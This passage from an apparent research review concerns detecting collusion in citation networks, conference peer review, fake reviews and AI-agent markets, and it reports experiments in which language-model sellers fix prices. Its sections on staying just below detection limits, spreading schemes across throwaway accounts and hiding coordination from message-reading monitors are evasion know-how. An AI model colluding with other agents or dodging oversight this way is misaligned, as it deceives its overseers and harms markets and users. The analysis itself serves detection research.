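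The apparent coordination between states was no longer statistically significant for any pair. For example, the campaigns of Egypt and the United Arab Emirates had seemed to have an unusual relationship with Qatar's, but the p-values were 0.49 for retweets and 0.44 for replies. This doesn't prove that the states acted separately. Pantè and colleagues also warn that choosing the ordinary users by hashtag may have made some comparison groups too broad or too narrow.

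A comparison group can reflect innocent causes that nobody thought to put in a null model. A developer could give the same prompt, tools and sources to agents that can't communicate, and measure how often their answers match to estimate how much similarity to expect without contact. This wouldn't provide a baseline for agents assigned to work as a team, because honest teams have to communicate.

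## How much can a group gain without being detected?

A group that knows how a test works can stay just below its limits, so the test's value depends on how much the group can still gain. The recipient-only citation test, for example, flags a journal that receives at least 15% of its citations through excessive links. A journal with 510 honest citations, none of them through such links, could receive 89 more from colluding donors and stay below 15%, raising its impact factor by 17%.

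Some of the best evidence on how much a group can gain undetected comes from studies of peer review at computer science conferences, in which researchers planted colluding groups of many sizes in realistic data.

### Reviewers who bid on one another's papers

Large computer science conferences ask reviewers to bid on the papers they want to review. An algorithm assigns the papers using the bids and the similarity between each paper's text and the reviewer's own publications. Many reviewers are also authors, so a group can agree to bid on one another's papers and review them favourably. In July 2026 the organisers of AAAI-27, a large AI conference, reported evidence of such coordination, as Zhou, Li and colleagues note in *CABAL* (2026).

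In *On the Detection of Reviewer-Author Collusion Rings From Paper Bidding*, Jecmen, Shah and colleagues (2024) tested whether bids and authorship alone could expose these groups. They used two datasets and assumed that all the reviewers in them were honest. The first has real bids by 596 reviewers on 526 papers at a 2021 AI conference. It doesn't name the papers' authors, so for each paper the researchers treated three randomly chosen people with a conflict of interest as the authors. The second has 2,483 reviewers and 2,446 papers, with real authors but synthetic bids modelled on a 2016 conference.

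In one version of the network, a link runs from reviewer A to reviewer B if A bid on at least one of B's papers. A group's density is the share of possible links among its members that are present. Ten reviewers have 90 possible links, so a density of 0.8 means 72 links. To plant a group, the researchers chose reviewers at random and added links among them until the group reached a set density. They did this 50 times for each combination of size and density.

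They then ran several detectors. The simplest finds the group with the most links per member. Another finds the group whose links most exceed one-third of the possible links among its members. A third, TellTail, compares the number of links within a group with the number expected from its members' total links. On a second version of the network, which links reviewers to papers, they also tried an influential detector of fake reviews and followers from Hooi, Song and colleagues' *FRAUDAR* (2016).

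When ten colluders bid on all of one another's papers, the group flagged by the best detector overlapped with the true group by only 31% on average. This overlap is the number of reviewers in both groups divided by the number in either. If the detector always flagged ten reviewers, 31% would mean that about five were colluders and five were innocent. The same average could also come from a mix of complete successes and complete failures.

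Larger groups were easier to find. On the first dataset, FRAUDAR did very well with 20 or more colluders who made at least 80% of the possible bids on one another's papers. It failed entirely with 14 colluders who made all of the possible bids.

### Why honest groups set the limit

No search can pick out a colluding group by its bids if honest groups bid the same way. The second dataset contains many groups of four honest reviewers who each bid on every paper by the other three, so a detector that flagged four colluders for doing this would also flag those honest groups.

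No group of eight to 12 honest reviewers in the first dataset has every possible link, but the detectors still missed the planted groups that do. The group's size isn't known in advance, so a detector has to compare small, dense groups with larger, looser ones. Ten reviewers with all 90 possible links have nine links per member. Sixty reviewers in one research field with a third of their possible links have almost 20 per member, so the simplest detector would select the larger group. A better detector might avoid this error, but it couldn't tell apart groups with identical bidding patterns.

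Jecmen and colleagues then assigned reviewers to the papers to measure what the colluders gained. Each paper had three reviewers, and a positive bid doubled the score used to match a reviewer to a paper. In the first dataset, undetected groups got a member assigned to review up to 30% of their papers, and up to 54% of their members had at least one paper reviewed by another colluder. In the second dataset, these figures were up to 24% and 35%.

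The table gives some of the individual results. The last column is a rough estimate of how many of the group's papers would go to another member if the conference assigned reviewers at random.

| Dataset | Colluders | Density | Papers reviewed by another colluder | Estimate for random assignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First** | 16 | 0.8 of possible bids | 30% | 7% |
| **Second** | 12 | 0.9 of possible links | 21% | 1% |
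| **Second** | 14 | 0.8 of possible links | 22% | 2% |
| **Second** | 26 | 0.8 of possible bids | 26% | 3% |

Detection is hardest to improve for the group of 12, because many honest groups in the dataset have the same size and density. The detectors did poorly on the other three groups, but better methods might find them.

### The trade-off between gain and visibility

Getting a friendly reviewer doesn't guarantee acceptance, since the other two reviewers may disagree. *Looking for Bidding Teammates* (Xing and Brian, 2026) simulated a conference with 6,000 papers and 9,000 reviewers to estimate how much collusion improves the chance of acceptance. Two reviewers who helped each other raised their papers' chance from 25.0% to 28.2%. At that rate, a colluder would have to submit about 31 papers to get one extra acceptance. The gain peaked at 4.8 percentage points in groups of four, because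 members of larger groups competed for the same three review slots.

In another test, 5% of reviewers colluded and each detector could flag up to 5% of the honest ones. Xing and Brian report F1 scores, which combine precision and recall. The table shows the largest share of colluders that the best detector could have found, given its F1 score.

| Strategy | Collusive bids that led to the assignment | Colluders found, at most | Honest papers displaced |
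|---|---|---|---|
| **Pairs that bid openly on each other's papers** | 31% | 16% | Not reported |
| **Pairs that also bid on similar honest papers** | 27% | 37% | 51 |
| **Rings where each member helps only one other** | 26% | 11% | 13 |
| **Combination that also manipulates text similarity** | 67% | 24% | 70 |

The rings were the hardest to detect but also did the least damage, because each member received only one favourable review. The honest-looking bids backfired because reviewers who bid more widely were more likely to form a two-way link with an honest author by chance, which made them stand out to a detector that looks for such links.

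The combined strategy mostly avoided the trade-off. Group members adjusted their publication lists or papers so that the text-matching software rated them as suitable reviewers, which made the assignments more likely and less suspicious.

An organiser who watched only the average quality of accepted papers would also have missed the damage. The combined strategy displaced 70 honest papers, but mean quality fell by only 0.002 standard deviations because the displaced papers and their replacements were both close to the acceptance threshold.

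These figures depend on a simulation with several assumed values, and each detector used only one kind of evidence. A detector that combined bids, reviews and authorship might do better.

### Would text similarity help?

Jecmen and colleagues suggest adding text similarity, which could expose reviewers who bid outside their field. In a related approach, *Detecting Collusion in Peer Review* (2026) uses embeddings, which represent the meaning of reviewers' profiles as lists of numbers, to narrow the search for hidden groups. That method, too, has been tried only on planted collusion, because conferences keep their review data confidential and nobody knows who colluded.

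Hsieh, Raghunathan and Shah (2024) showed in *Vulnerability of Text-Matching in ML/AI Conference Reviewer Assignments to Collusions* that colluders can manipulate text similarity to be assigned their target papers, even when a conference uses no bids.

Colluders can also choose partners in their own field. Zhou and colleagues had AI agents play 140 reviewers at a conference with 100 invented papers, and formed rings of two or three reviewers with similar expertise. Even when all the agents were honest, 28% to 30% of the rings' target papers went to at least one of the intended partners. With collusion, 72% to 77% did. Text similarity would have made these assignments look reasonable.

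With 18 colluders, one search for dense groups flagged 89 of the 140 reviewers, including 16 of the colluders. A random selection of 89 would have included about 11. When Zhou and colleagues gave TellTail only the strongest bids, it flagged about four reviewers on average, three of them colluders, but missed the other 15.

The strongest bids helped expose colluders, who placed them on every target paper, while honest reviewers placed them on only 16% to 18% of the same papers. Colluders could hide by placing fewer strong bids, but they would probably get fewer of the papers they wanted.

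### How sparse must a group be to escape every test?

There is also a mathematical limit that no detector can beat. Arias-Castro and Verzelen (2013), in *Community Detection in Random Networks*, consider a network of *n* nodes in which any two are linked with probability *p*. A hidden group of *k* nodes has a higher probability *q* of links among its members. The following quantity measures how unusual a density of *q* is against the background:

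$$H_p(q) = q\ln\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}$$

In large networks, a search through all groups of size *k* reliably reveals that a dense group exists if

$$\frac{k\,H_p(q)}{2\ln(n/k)} > 1$$

If the ratio stays below 1 and the group is too small to noticeably change the total number of links, no test does much better than guessing. The logarithm accounts for the number of possible groups, since a larger network has more places where a dense group can arise by chance.

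If ten agents among 10,000 collude and the background probability is 1%, the ratio reaches 1 when *H* is 1.38, which corresponds to a *q* of about 0.45. At this limit of detection, the group could have about 20 of its 45 possible links, compared with the 0.45 links expected by chance.

The practical limit for this network is slightly above 20 links within a group of ten. It is this high because 10,000 agents contain about 2.7 × 10³³ possible groups of ten. Even if nobody colluded, the expected number of groups would be about 680,000 with at least 20 links, about one with exactly 23, and below 0.01 with 24.

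A group in which every agent is linked to every other stands out at a much smaller size. The same network should contain about 416 such groups of four agents, but only 0.008 groups of five.

A larger group has to be sparser to stay hidden:

| Group size | Density at the limit | Links within the group | Links per member | Links per member by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **10** | 45% | 20 | 4.0 | 0.1 |
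| **20** | 26% | 49 | 4.9 | 0.2 |
| **50** | 13% | 155 | 6.2 | 0.5 |
| **100** | 8% | 380 | 7.6 | 1.0 |

If each link is worth the same, a group with ten times as many members needs 19 times as many links, and each member can gain less than twice as much. That gain is small compared with an agent's ordinary activity, since every agent in this network has about 100 links to others.

The formula is only a rough guide for groups this small. Arias-Castro and Verzelen prove it for networks that grow without limit and groups much larger than the logarithm of *n*, which is about 9 here. The example is also close to the sparse case, where counting triangles and other small patterns can help detect a group. *Community Detection in Sparse Random Networks* (Verzelen and Arias-Castro, 2013) treats that case separately.

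Detection is harder in practice because nobody can check 10³³ groups one by one, and faster methods generally need a denser group. Real networks also contain research fields and work teams, which are much denser than chance would produce. But the model records only whether a link exists. An investigator who also knows a link's weight, its timing or the content of the messages may find groups below this limit.

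### What FRAUDAR guarantees

FRAUDAR can limit fraud even if the fraudsters add honest-looking links. It examines a network of accounts and the products they review, or the people they follow. Each set *S* of accounts and products gets the score

$$g(S) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{(i,j)\in S}\frac{1}{\ln(d_j+5)}$$

The sum covers every link in the set from an account *i* to a product *j*, and $d_j$ is the total number of links that the product receives. Links to popular products therefore count for less. The algorithm starts with the whole network and repeatedly removes the account or product that contributes least. It returns the highest-scoring set it encounters.

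Hooi and colleagues prove that fake accounts can't lower their own group's score by reviewing honest products. Those reviews add links outside the group but don't change its size, its internal links or their weights. If the weights depended on how many reviews an account gave, fraudsters could lower the score by adding honest reviews, which would reduce the weight of their fake ones.

They also prove that the returned set has at least half the highest score of any set in the network. From this they derive a cap on undetected fraud. If *m* accounts promote *r* products, and at least a share *λ* of each product's links are fake, the number of fake links that can escape detection is at most

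$$2(m+r)\,g\,\ln(m/\lambda+5)$$

where *g* is the score of the set that FRAUDAR returns. In data from TripAdvisor, 50 fake accounts that promoted between 100 and 1,000 products would have to make fewer than 2% of the possible reviews. That is less than one fake review per product on average. The cap was looser in the other three networks they tested, because it depends mainly on the densest honest groups.

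FRAUDAR guarantees only partial detection, and only when the fraud is dense enough. Suppose the densest honest set has a score of 1. If a fraudulent set scores above 2, FRAUDAR will return a set that scores above 1, which must include at least some of the fraudsters or their customers. But the returned set may also include innocent accounts and leave out much of the fraud. A fraudulent set that scores below 1 can escape detection completely.

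Fraudsters can lower their score by using more accounts with fewer links each. *FraudTrap* (Ban, Huang and colleagues, 2018) cites a scheme on the Chinese social network Weibo in which three million fake accounts followed 20 customers, with a different subset of the accounts following each customer.

FraudTrap addresses this by comparing the customers with each other. Two products with honest reviews rarely have many reviewers in common, but fraudsters who reuse their accounts create these overlaps. In one test, Ban and colleagues planted 200 fake accounts that each reviewed about five of 50 products. FraudTrap still had an F1 score of 0.97, while FRAUDAR's performance dropped sharply. The method works because fraudsters need to reuse accounts to make a profit, but they may not need to if new accounts cost almost nothing.

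### Does spreading a scheme thinly cost agents less?

It probably does where agents can create accounts and write reviews with little effort. Human reviewers have difficulty creating fake accounts, may get another paper to review with every honest-looking bid, and need hours to write a convincing favourable review.

Xing and Brian model how this effort limits the number of partners. They assume that each additional partner raises the probability of detection by a fixed amount *β*. The best number of partners is then

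$$m^* = \frac{\rho(b-c-\pi d_0)-c_b}{2\rho\pi\beta}$$

Here *b* is the value of a favourable review, *c* the effort of writing one, *ρ* the probability that a bid succeeds and $c_b$ the cost of the bid. The penalty if caught is *π*, and $d_0$ is the part of the detection risk that doesn't depend on the number of partners. With the assumed values, the best number of partners is 4.6 if the effort of writing a review is 40% of the value of a favourable one. It rises to about 7.8 if AI assistance cuts the effort to 8%, and to 8.6 if the effort is zero. Even at zero effort, the number is limited because the detection risk keeps growing as partners are added.

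Finding partners may also carry little risk of detection. *Who Else Is In?* (Kaushik, Sivaprasad et al., 2026) describes an October 2026 experiment in which some agents recognised partners through ordinary public talk that monitors often did not flag.

A group's gain may be limited more by how many accounts it has than by the effort of posting ratings. At the typical fee that Xiong and colleagues found on Base, 1,000 ratings would cost about $3, plus the cost of funding the accounts. If an operator used each account only once, no two agents would share a reviewer, and FraudTrap would find no overlap. But an agent with 1,000 ratings from accounts that never rated anyone else would still look unusual, and the payments that funded the accounts might connect them.

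New accounts also prevent evidence from building up. Suppose that, under a null model, one agent is expected to give another 100 ratings. It could give about 45 extra, or 45%, before the p-value fell below 0.00001. Once the expected number reached 10,000, it could give only about 430 extra, or 4%. A journal can therefore inflate its citations by a smaller percentage without detection as its record grows, whereas an agent that returns under a new name starts again with an empty record.

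## How does collusion among AI models differ from collusion among people?

Most differences between AI agents and people make tests built for journals less reliable. These differences concern the agents' names, their tendency to behave alike, their ability to coordinate without messages, and their motives. But investigators also have a large advantage with agents, because they can run them again under changed conditions.

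### Names that cost almost nothing

An AI agent's operator can open a new account in seconds, but members of a citation cartel are harder to replace. A publisher can't easily replace a suppressed donor journal, because a new journal's citations don't count until Clarivate indexes it. Inventing an author is easier than founding a journal, but an invented author can't cite anyone until a journal publishes a paper under that name.

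Suppose a recipient has 600 ratings, and 120 of them come from one operator, who can spread them over any number of accounts that rate nobody else. CIDRE treats each account as a separate donor and never expects less than one rating from it:

| Accounts | Ratings from each | p-value of each link | Does CIDRE find the scheme? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 120 | Practically zero | Yes |
| **12** | 10 | 0.0000001 | Yes |
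| **30** | 4 | 0.02 | No |
| **120** | 1 | 0.63 | No |

With 12 accounts, every link is still far heavier than expected, and the recipient gets 20% of its ratings through such links. With 30 accounts, the links can't count as excessive however large the network is, because the Benjamini–Hochberg limit never rises above 0.01. The simple rule that did well for journals fails with only two accounts, because each would give 10% of the recipient's ratings, which is below the rule's 15% limit.

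Agents can easily take new names, which makes collusion harder to detect, mainly for outsiders. A developer that runs the agents can give each one an identifier that the agent can't change. An outsider might try to match accounts by looking for agents that behave alike, but agents with different owners often behave alike too.

### Copies that agree without contact

Language models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured this on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice tests. On the first, which covered 71 models and 14,042 questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same answer 60% of the time. Random guessing among the three wrong options would give 33%. On the second, which covered 349 models and had more options per question, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for guessing. Models from the same company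 shared wrong answers more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

In an extreme case, a Google model and a model from the company Writer were both wrong on roughly 3,000 questions and gave the same wrong answer on all but about four. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models. One may be a version of the other, but someone who saw only the answers would suspect copying.

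AI models' errors are much more alike than people's, at least in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77 over 568 questions, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. It gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

A null model that assumes random guessing would flag ordinary pairs of models. If two models are both wrong on 100 four-option questions and give the same wrong answer on 60 of them, as an average pair on the first leaderboard would, the p-value is about 0.00000004. If the null model instead assumes that 60% of shared errors match, 60 matches is the expected number.

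Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, estimate the expected number of matches from the other models that took the same test. For two models with error rates $p_i$ and $p_j$, they calculate

$$\text{expected matches} = \frac{p_i p_j}{p_i + p_j - p_i p_j} \times \bar{h}$$

as a share of the questions that at least one of the two gets wrong. The fraction is the probability that both are wrong on such a question if their errors are independent. The second term, $\bar{h}$, is the average probability that two wrong answers from the other models coincide. It is high for questions with one tempting wrong option. If each model is wrong on 30% of questions and $\bar{h}$ is 0.6, the expected share is about 11%.

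Matches above this baseline don't prove that two models communicated, because models with a common origin could also exceed it. Across 38 models and ten families of tests, pairs that produced text in similar ways shared somewhat more wrong answers than the baseline predicted.

An operator can measure the baseline directly for copies of a single model. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) did this in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, using 15 models and 529 questions that call for a rough numerical estimate. Each model answered each question about 350 times. The errors of two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.59 for answers from different models.

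The researchers then split each error into the model's average error on that question and a remainder specific to that answer. Before the agents in a team communicated, their remainders were practically unrelated, with correlations between −0.01 and 0.03. The copies were alike only because they shared the average error. If their remainders had been clearly correlated, an investigator would have had good reason to look for a connection.

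That connection doesn't require contact. Some teams had received a different version of the prompt, and when Fortuna and Bertalanič ignored this, the correlation for one model rose to 0.65. An operator who knows the model and the prompt can correct for both, but an outsider who sees only the answers usually can't.

Similarity between models also affects how they rate each other, and ratings are the agents' closest counterpart to citations. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine models judge whether other models' answers were correct. The judges gave higher ratings to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers accounted for accuracy. One Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model scored higher on the multiple-choice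 version of the test (51% to 41%).

Agents that run on similar models may give each other high ratings without having agreed to. A null model could allow for this by treating each family of models as a block, but it would then also miss collusion within a family. Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable, so the problem may grow.

### High prices without a word

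Sellers can keep prices high together without creating any of the recorded links that the citation tests need.

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues let pairs of simple learning programs set prices in a simulated market. The programs saw past prices but couldn't communicate. The researchers measured the result by

$$\Delta = \frac{\bar{\pi} - \pi^N}{\pi^M - \pi^N}$$

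where $\bar{\pi}$ is the sellers' average profit, $\pi^N$ the profit under competition and $\pi^M$ the profit if they acted as a single monopolist. A value of 0 means competition and 1 means full collusion. The programs reached between 0.7 and 0.9.

A program may charge too much simply because it has learned badly, so Calvano and colleagues don't treat high prices alone as proof of collusion and also checked whether the programs punished price cuts. When one program cut its price, the other cut its own for a while, and then both gradually returned to the high price. The researchers also made the programs give less weight to future profits, which should make the threat of punishment less effective. At one such setting, $\Delta$ fell from above 0.8 to 0.16.

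These programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn, but language models are much faster. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) told two GPT-4 sellers to maximise long-run profit, and within 300 rounds the sellers' prices were well above the competitive level. Later tests with GPT-5.2 gave similar results. Prices differed greatly between two versions of the instructions, even though neither mentioned collusion.

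How much AI sellers gain from collusion also depends on the model. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) tested a cheap model from each of four companies, with little or no reasoning, in markets with four sellers. When all four sellers ran the same model, Claude reached 79% of the possible gain from collusion, Gemini 72% and DeepSeek 24%. GPT gained nothing, because its prices drifted above the monopoly level and drove customers away. These figures may not apply to the companies' stronger models.

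*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) argues from theory that sellers with unequal patience find it harder to keep prices high, because the less patient seller has more reason to undercut. But Lee found that mixing models didn't by itself reduce collusion. Judging by how the models behaved in single-model markets, mixed markets that included Gemini were more collusive than expected, and those that included Claude were less collusive than expected.

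Whether language models keep prices high can depend as much on the set-up as on the model. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) found that language models could keep prices high when they saw every past price and set a new one each round. Prices moved towards the competitive level when the models saw only summaries and changed their pricing plan every 25 rounds. Bichler and colleagues avoid the word "collusion" because of its meaning in competition law, which generally requires an agreement.

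The seller whose high prices help the others may not earn the most. In Lee's mixed markets, Gemini set the highest prices, but Claude and DeepSeek charged slightly less and earned more. Gemini resembled a donor journal in that it benefited others, but it sent them nothing. An investigator could record a link whenever one seller follows another's price, but honest sellers also watch their rivals and react to the same costs, so these links would give a test such as CIDRE little evidence of collusion.

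The evidence differs when sellers can talk. *An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models* describes auctions among three buyers and three sellers with an optional chat. Nobody suggested using the chat to coordinate, but agents proposed minimum prices and took turns winning trades. OpenAI's o3 model read the logs and scored each game for illegal conduct. The share of games that scored at least seven out of ten ranged from 19% for one version of Grok 3 to 75% for Grok 4.

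These shares are rough because o3 both produced the scores and was one of the models tested, and the scores don't measure how much the messages raised prices. But the messages contain explicit agreements, which a count of who wrote to whom would not reveal. Agents could evade a monitor that reads messages by hiding their meaning in ordinary-looking text, but a test that counts messages would still include them.

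### Running the agents again

An operator who suspects an AI agent of colluding can repeat the task without the suspected partner, or without the channel between them, and measure the difference. Nobody can find out what a journal's authors would have cited if two editors had never met.

*Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025), by Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, describes an experiment in which five sellers and five buyers, all AI agents, traded metal for 30 rounds. The metal was worth $80 to the sellers and $100 to the buyers, so the competitive price was $90. The sellers could message each other in ten sessions but not in ten others.

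If the two conditions have average prices $\bar{x}_1$ and $\bar{x}_2$ with standard errors $SE_1$ and $SE_2$, the gap and its approximate 95% confidence interval are

$$(\bar{x}_1 - \bar{x}_2) \pm 1.96\sqrt{SE_1^2 + SE_2^2}$$

The standard errors below are estimates from the published confidence intervals:

| | With messages | Without messages | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sessions** | 10 | 10 | |
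| **Average price** | $90.52 | $87.71 | $2.81 |
| **Standard error** | $1.23 | $0.90 | $1.52 |
| **95% confidence interval** | $88.06 to $92.87 | $86.18 to $89.69 | −$0.17 to $5.79 |

The messages probably raised prices, but ten sessions per condition are too few to be sure. With 40 sessions per condition, the standard error of the gap would be about half as large, so the same $2.81 gap would have an interval of roughly $1.30 to $4.30, which excludes zero. An operator can pay for more runs to reduce the uncertainty, whereas a journal's history can't be rerun.

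A higher price also didn't clearly benefit the sellers. Their average total profit was $451 with messages and $613 without, though both figures are very uncertain. Agrawal and colleagues still found clear signs in the sellers' reasoning that they were trying to coordinate.

The comparison without contact is essential, because agents' results can change for other reasons. In one of Fortuna and Bertalanič's experiments, agents read their teammates' estimates and revised their own over two further rounds. Their average error fell slightly, and an observer might have credited the exchange. But the error fell at least as much when agents revised their answers alone:

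| | With teammates' answers | Alone |
|---|---|---|
| **Change in average error (powers of ten)** | −0.021 | −0.029 |
| **Spread of answers before revision** | 0.221 | 0.221 |
| **Spread of answers after revision** | 0.048 | 0.427 |

Contact between the agents strongly affected the spread of their answers but didn't improve the score. A rerun can therefore show that agents influenced each other even when they gained nothing from it. It doesn't show that they did anything wrong, since these agents were supposed to read each other's answers.

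When agents are allowed to communicate, stopping them from doing so also removes honest help, so a lower score afterward is weak evidence of collusion. A better test would let them keep communicating but replace the suspected partner with a new agent that has the same abilities and none of the shared history. If the score drops, it depended on that particular partner, and the investigator can examine what the two agents exchanged.

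An operator can also restart a run in the middle. Fish and colleagues returned to early rounds of their price experiments and replaced one seller's written plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war. They tested three such sentences on each of two sellers in 12 rounds of 42 sessions, for a total of 3,024 restarts. The new plans led to substantially higher prices, so the fear of a price war expressed in the sellers' plans helped cause the high prices. Fish and colleagues contrast this with a study of human managers, in which researchers could compare managers' beliefs with how they set prices but couldn't change a belief and replay the decision.

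Only someone who controls the agents and can restore their environment can rerun them. An outsider can't rerun the raters on a public blockchain, and OpenAI couldn't have returned the German wiki and its moderator to their earlier state. Agents might also behave better if they recognise a rerun as a test, though none of these experiments measured that.

### Motives and penalties

An editor who joins a citation cartel may hope to raise the journal's ranking and advance their own career, but risks harming both. An agent's motive in these experiments comes mostly from the goal in its instructions, and a few sentences can change how hard it pursues that goal.

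Agrawal and colleagues gave some sellers a message from a supposed chief executive, who threatened to decommission them if their profit margins were too low. Others learned that a monitor was reading their messages and that colluders would lose their trading licence. All the sellers could send messages:

| Added to the instructions | Average price | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| **Nothing** | $90.52 | $88.06 to $92.87 |
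| **Warning about the monitor** | $86.24 | $85.15 to $87.30 |
| **Pressure for profit** | $96.26 | $95.84 to $96.60 |
| **Both** | $96.16 | $95.65 to $96.55 |

The warning lowered prices by $4.28, a drop unlikely to be due to chance. But it had almost no effect on sellers who were also under pressure to make a profit. A developer who tests a warning on sellers without that pressure could therefore greatly overestimate its effect.

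It is less clear that the sellers anticipated a penalty as a person would. The warning also showed them what the market's organisers disapproved of, and they may simply have avoided it. The monitor could also limit the sellers' messages to five characters if it found serious collusion, so the lower prices could come from the warning, the restriction or both.

Telling language models not to collude seems less effective than enforcing the rules. *Institutional AI* (2026) studied markets in which models chose how much to sell. According to Lee, collusion fell when an outside system enforced the rules, but not when the instructions only forbade collusion.

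Penalties work well on programs that learn directly from them. Idowu and colleagues describe a simulation by Chica and others in which pricing programs lost reward whenever they charged more than the market average. As the penalty grew, collusion fell almost to zero. A language model that has finished training doesn't learn this way, so it can respond to a penalty only if its instructions or memory mention the penalty. Its developer might also avoid the penalty by releasing a slightly altered model under a new name.

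CIDRE works the same way whether or not a donor expects a reward, because motive isn't one of its inputs. This is useful for detecting collusion among agents, which may help others at their own expense, as some did before the Hugging Face attack.

Motive matters more for how well colluders hide. People who fear punishment have reason to conceal an agreement, whereas OpenAI's agents discussed theirs openly on the message board and the wiki. That has made collusion among agents easier to prove than collusion among editors, once somebody finds the messages. This may change if developers penalise agents during training whenever a monitor flags them, because the agents could learn to avoid the monitor instead of learning not to collude. Idowu and colleagues list this as an open problem, and it is still a conjecture that agents would respond to citation-style tests in this way.

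## What should follow a flag, and can the score itself be protected?

A flag is a reason to examine a group. When collusion is rare, most flagged groups may be innocent, and someone has to decide what happens to each flagged group. The alternative is to change the score so that agents gain less from colluding, which doesn't require identifying the colluders.

Idowu and colleagues sort the human defences against collusion into five families and look for a counterpart to each among AI agents. Here is an example of each:

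| Family | Among people | Among agents |
|---|---|---|
| **Sanctions** | Clarivate withholds a journal's impact factor | A platform withholds an agent's rating |
| **Leniency and whistleblowing** | An authority spares the first cartel member to confess | Agents report cheating through a channel that somebody reads |
| **Monitoring and auditing** | Clarivate checks citations every year | Probes and other models examine agents' records |
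| **Market design** | A conference assigns reviewers partly at random | Ratings depend on payments that are costly to fake |
| **Governance** | Rules settle who decides and how a journal returns | Rules settle who may read the logs and stop the agents |

### A sanction without an accusation

In a statement of its policy, Clarivate describes suppression as a decision based on "quantifiable criteria", so it never has to prove an agreement.

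The company keeps its exact procedure secret, so an honest editor can't check in advance whether a journal would pass, but a cartel also can't work out how many citations it could safely exchange.

The penalties vary in severity. In 2020 Clarivate gave 15 journals only an "editorial expression of concern", according to Retraction Watch (2020). Clarivate continues to count a suppressed journal's citations. If these include the citations the journal gives, it can still raise other journals' impact factors.

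In its 2025 list, Clarivate promises to monitor the journals and restore their scores once the anomalous citation patterns are resolved. A journal can therefore regain its score without confessing or proving its innocence.

Clarivate may also review whether a suppressed journal still belongs in its index, the Web of Science, and removal is a much harsher penalty than suppression. Retraction Watch's *Clarivate removes hold on mega-journal Heliyon after internal audit, 650+ retractions* reports that Clarivate lifted its hold on *Heliyon*, but *Cureus*, which was on hold over the quality of its articles, lost both its place in the index and its impact factor.

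Clarivate accuses nobody when it suppresses a journal, but suppression can still hurt authors who knew nothing about the journal's citations, because universities use impact factors when they decide on jobs and promotions. Clarivate leaves publishers to find out who was responsible, and they can question their editors. Taylor & Francis told Retraction Watch that it was already investigating one of the journals suppressed in 2025 when Clarivate notified the company.

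### Does suppression deter?

CIDRE no longer flagged any of the suppressed groups that Kojaku and colleagues had detected about a year after the penalty. This may show that the penalty worked, especially on the seven groups that CIDRE had flagged for several years before it.

But a group can escape CIDRE without stopping. If the donor in the worked example gave 50 of its 120 citations to other journals, the donor score would fall from 0.24 to 0.14 and the recipient score from 0.20 to about 0.13. Both would be below the 0.15 threshold, so CIDRE would report nothing even though 58% of the excess citations continued. A recipient could also find a new donor, and the new pair wouldn't count as the old group because a match requires two journals in common.

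Some groups might have disappeared without the penalty. Clarivate acts when a pattern is extreme, and extreme years tend to be followed by more ordinary ones. The 159 groups that CIDRE flagged but Clarivate didn't suppress could serve as a comparison. If most of them also vanished within a year or two, the penalty would explain little of the disappearance.

The record of suppressed groups also doesn't show whether the penalty discourages other journals from starting cartels. That would require knowing how many cartels would exist without the penalty.

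Even if suppression works on journals, it may not work on agents, because their operators can easily register new ones. The penalty would have to fall on something harder to replace, such as the operator's deposit or platform access.

### Who would play Clarivate's part?

Clarivate has nearly all the relevant data and controls the score, but it doesn't run the journals. Nobody seems to be in the same position for AI agents. A developer can read its own agents' logs and stop the agents, but it has a commercial interest in what it finds. On a public blockchain everybody can read the ratings, but no central operator can withhold a score. Users of ERC-8004 choose which reviewers to include in an average, so the nearest equivalent to Clarivate there would be somebody who publishes a list of reviewers to ignore.

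Inside a company, the decision can pass through several stages. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four automated layers before a human responds: activation probes, a model that reviews the agent's behaviour, an agent that investigates, and a further automated investigation. These layers could remove many false alarms if they make different mistakes, as a probe and a model that reads text might.

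Detecting collusion requires at least one layer of review that combines different agents' records, because each agent's part can look harmless on its own, as it did before the Hugging Face attack. A human reviewer who sees only one agent's transcript could miss the collusion as easily as a monitor could.

OpenAI also offers monitoring to its customers. According to OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a flag means that somebody needs to review an agent's actions, not that the agent disobeyed its instructions. The system can still stop a conversation immediately. Like suppressing a journal, this imposes a consequence before any finding of guilt, but a paused task is far easier to restore than a journal's reputation. An innocent group should be able to recover easily from the first response to a flag.

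Reading the records is expensive. According to *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026), Wijk and colleagues spent roughly $400,000 on AI analysis of the Hugging Face attack. They had about 1,300 transcripts, some millions of tokens (word fragments) long, so each cost about $300 to analyze, ignoring the message board. Suppose, as in the earlier example, a test flagged 109 groups and only nine were guilty. If each group had five agents with transcripts as long as these, reading them all would cost about $170,000, with more than nine-tenths of it spent on innocent groups.

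The investigators also depended on OpenAI, the company they were investigating, and repeatedly had to ask it for more capacity, which rose from 40 million to 400 million tokens per minute. An outside body with a permanent role would need guaranteed access to the logs and the computing power to read them.

Agents could do some of this work themselves, as DeepMind's protesters did, if somebody read their reports in time. But colluders could also report honest agents, so somebody would still have to check the reports.

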